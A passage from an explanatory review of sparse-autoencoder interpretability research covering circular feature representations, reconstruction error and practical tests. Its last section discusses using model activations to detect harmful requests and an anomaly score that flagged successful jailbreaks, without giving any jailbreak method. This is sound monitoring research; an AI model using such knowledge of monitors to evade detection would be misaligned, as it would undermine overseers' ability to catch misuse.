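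### Features that need more than one direction

In the toy autoencoder, each feature is one number and has one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports exceptions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles, each of which needs two dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calendar arithmetic. With the days spaced evenly around a circle, adding two days to Monday is a turn of two sevenths, and going from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

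Bhalla and colleagues report curved arrangements for several other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including age, temperature and colour. When they moved activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bhalla and colleagues found the curves by varying one continuous quantity, such as temperature, while holding the rest of the sentence nearly constant. Activations that depend smoothly on one quantity will trace out some curve in any model, so this doesn't show how much of a model's ordinary activity lies on curves. Moving gradually between any two points should also change predictions smoothly, because the network's output changes continuously with its activations. Intervening on the calendar circles during arithmetic is a stronger test because it connects the shape to a computation.

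Even the finding that models represent weekdays on a circle is disputed. A plot of the activations can also show a circle if each day has its own direction, as long as neighbouring days are more similar than distant ones. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the finding in Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Sentences that leave two days possible can help distinguish a continuous circle from separate directions. If the model uses a circle, uncertainty between Monday and Thursday might move the activation around it, past Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day has its own direction, the activation should be a mixture of the Monday and Thursday directions.

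Suppose that some features do need several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an ordinary dictionary can then have to split them. Let a feature of size $t$ fill $d$ dimensions, and let the dictionary use at most $k$ directions at a time, with $k < d$. To keep the reconstruction error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions must be at least

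$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. A circle has $d = 2$. If the dictionary can use only one direction for each point, but with either sign, 16 evenly spaced directions keep the error within 10 percent of the radius, and 158 keep it within 1 percent. If it can use two directions at once, two are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

Even then, a sparsity penalty encourages splitting, because an extra direction halfway between the two lowers the penalty, as it did with "the" and physics. Here the extra direction divides one feature into pieces instead of joining two features. The feature for base64 text might have split for a similar reason, but nobody has shown that it did.

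Dalili and Mahdavi propose a dictionary whose units are groups of directions. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 features from an ordinary dictionary and 8 groups from their own that responded to the names of months. The top 12 features accounted for 28 percent of the activity in their set, while the top 2 groups accounted for 67 percent of theirs. One group contained the complete circle of months. The new design also had less absorption, but its reconstructions were worse on GPT-2.

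A dictionary could represent a curve with a small, fixed set of features that span the whole curve, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries tend to do some of both on language-model activations. The researchers therefore looked for features that tend to be active together, or that tend to exclude each other, since features covering different stretches of one curve should rarely be active at once. This method recovered known curves without labels, but it is unreliable when a feature covers parts of several curves.

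The claim that every feature is a single direction is probably false, though nobody knows how many exceptions there are. The claim came partly from the toy autoencoder, for which Elhage and colleagues chose inputs where each feature was a single number. The one-layer transformer's contribution is less clear, because a one-layer model could use features that represent the weekdays as points on a circle. Its linear unembedding could read the day from the circle, since the direction for Wednesday has its largest dot product with Wednesday's point. A sparse autoencoder might then learn separate features for the days, and nobody looking at them one at a time would notice the circle.

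### What the dictionaries leave out

Incomplete reconstruction, the main gap in the one-layer study, also affects dictionaries for larger models. The TopK autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 left about 11 percent of the variance unexplained. The measured effect on predictions depends on the baseline. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary of Leask and colleagues recovered 91.5 percent of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, but 87.6 percent relative to replacing them with their average. This supports the warning by Bricken and colleagues that comparing with zero makes a dictionary look better than it is.

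Some of the error comes from missing features. On text where the "make sure" feature was active, the squared error was 3.29 for the dictionary without it and 2.52 for the one with it. On other text, the errors were closer, at 2.70 and 2.23. If all of the error came from missing features, larger dictionaries would gradually remove it.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple linear map from the original activations could predict about half of an autoencoder's error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in that vector's size. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Rare features that a dictionary hasn't yet learned would explain part of this pattern, but the autoencoder seems to introduce some error of its own. The one-layer study couldn't separate these two sources of error, so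 its long tail of rare features may have been only part of the reason its reconstructions fell short.

### Practical tasks

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools for a practical job, which the one-layer study had not done. The job was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. A linear classifier that read the model's activations directly did better than classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features. Classifiers trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of those activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

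One reply is that the test favours the classifier, because someone has already decided what to look for and labelled examples of it. A dictionary needs no labels, so it may be more useful for discovering something nobody thought to look for, like the distinction between kinds of base64 text. Discovery is a narrower use than monitoring a model for every dangerous property, which was one of the original hopes.

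Bhalla and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that many disappointing results come from reading features one at a time when the model's concepts are curved. Increasing a single feature can then push the activations off the curve into a region the model rarely uses, which would explain why steering a model with one feature is often unreliable. Autoencoders trained from different seeds could also divide the same curve in different but equally valid ways. This explanation is plausible for concepts such as temperature, but it is harder to apply to harmful intent, where nobody has shown a curve and a single linear classifier already works well.

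Some applications don't need individual features to be right. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a dictionary to measure how unusual an input is for a model. They started with a small GPT-2 model that had learned only from simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more features became active in one of its middle layers. They combine this effect with the reconstruction error in a single score:

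$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \ln\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the typical reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on one example in a thousand adds about 6.9 times its activation. An input therefore scores highly if the dictionary reconstructs it badly or if it activates rare features.

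The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Typos in 5 percent of the words lowered its accuracy on a standard set of exam questions from 67 to 51 percent, and more typos activated more features. The dictionary also flagged successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Suresh and colleagues describe the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers. A simpler reading is that a dictionary trained on ordinary text needs more features to describe unusual activations, regardless of how the model processes them. Under either reading, the score can work even if another seed would have produced different features, because it depends on how well the whole dictionary fits the input.
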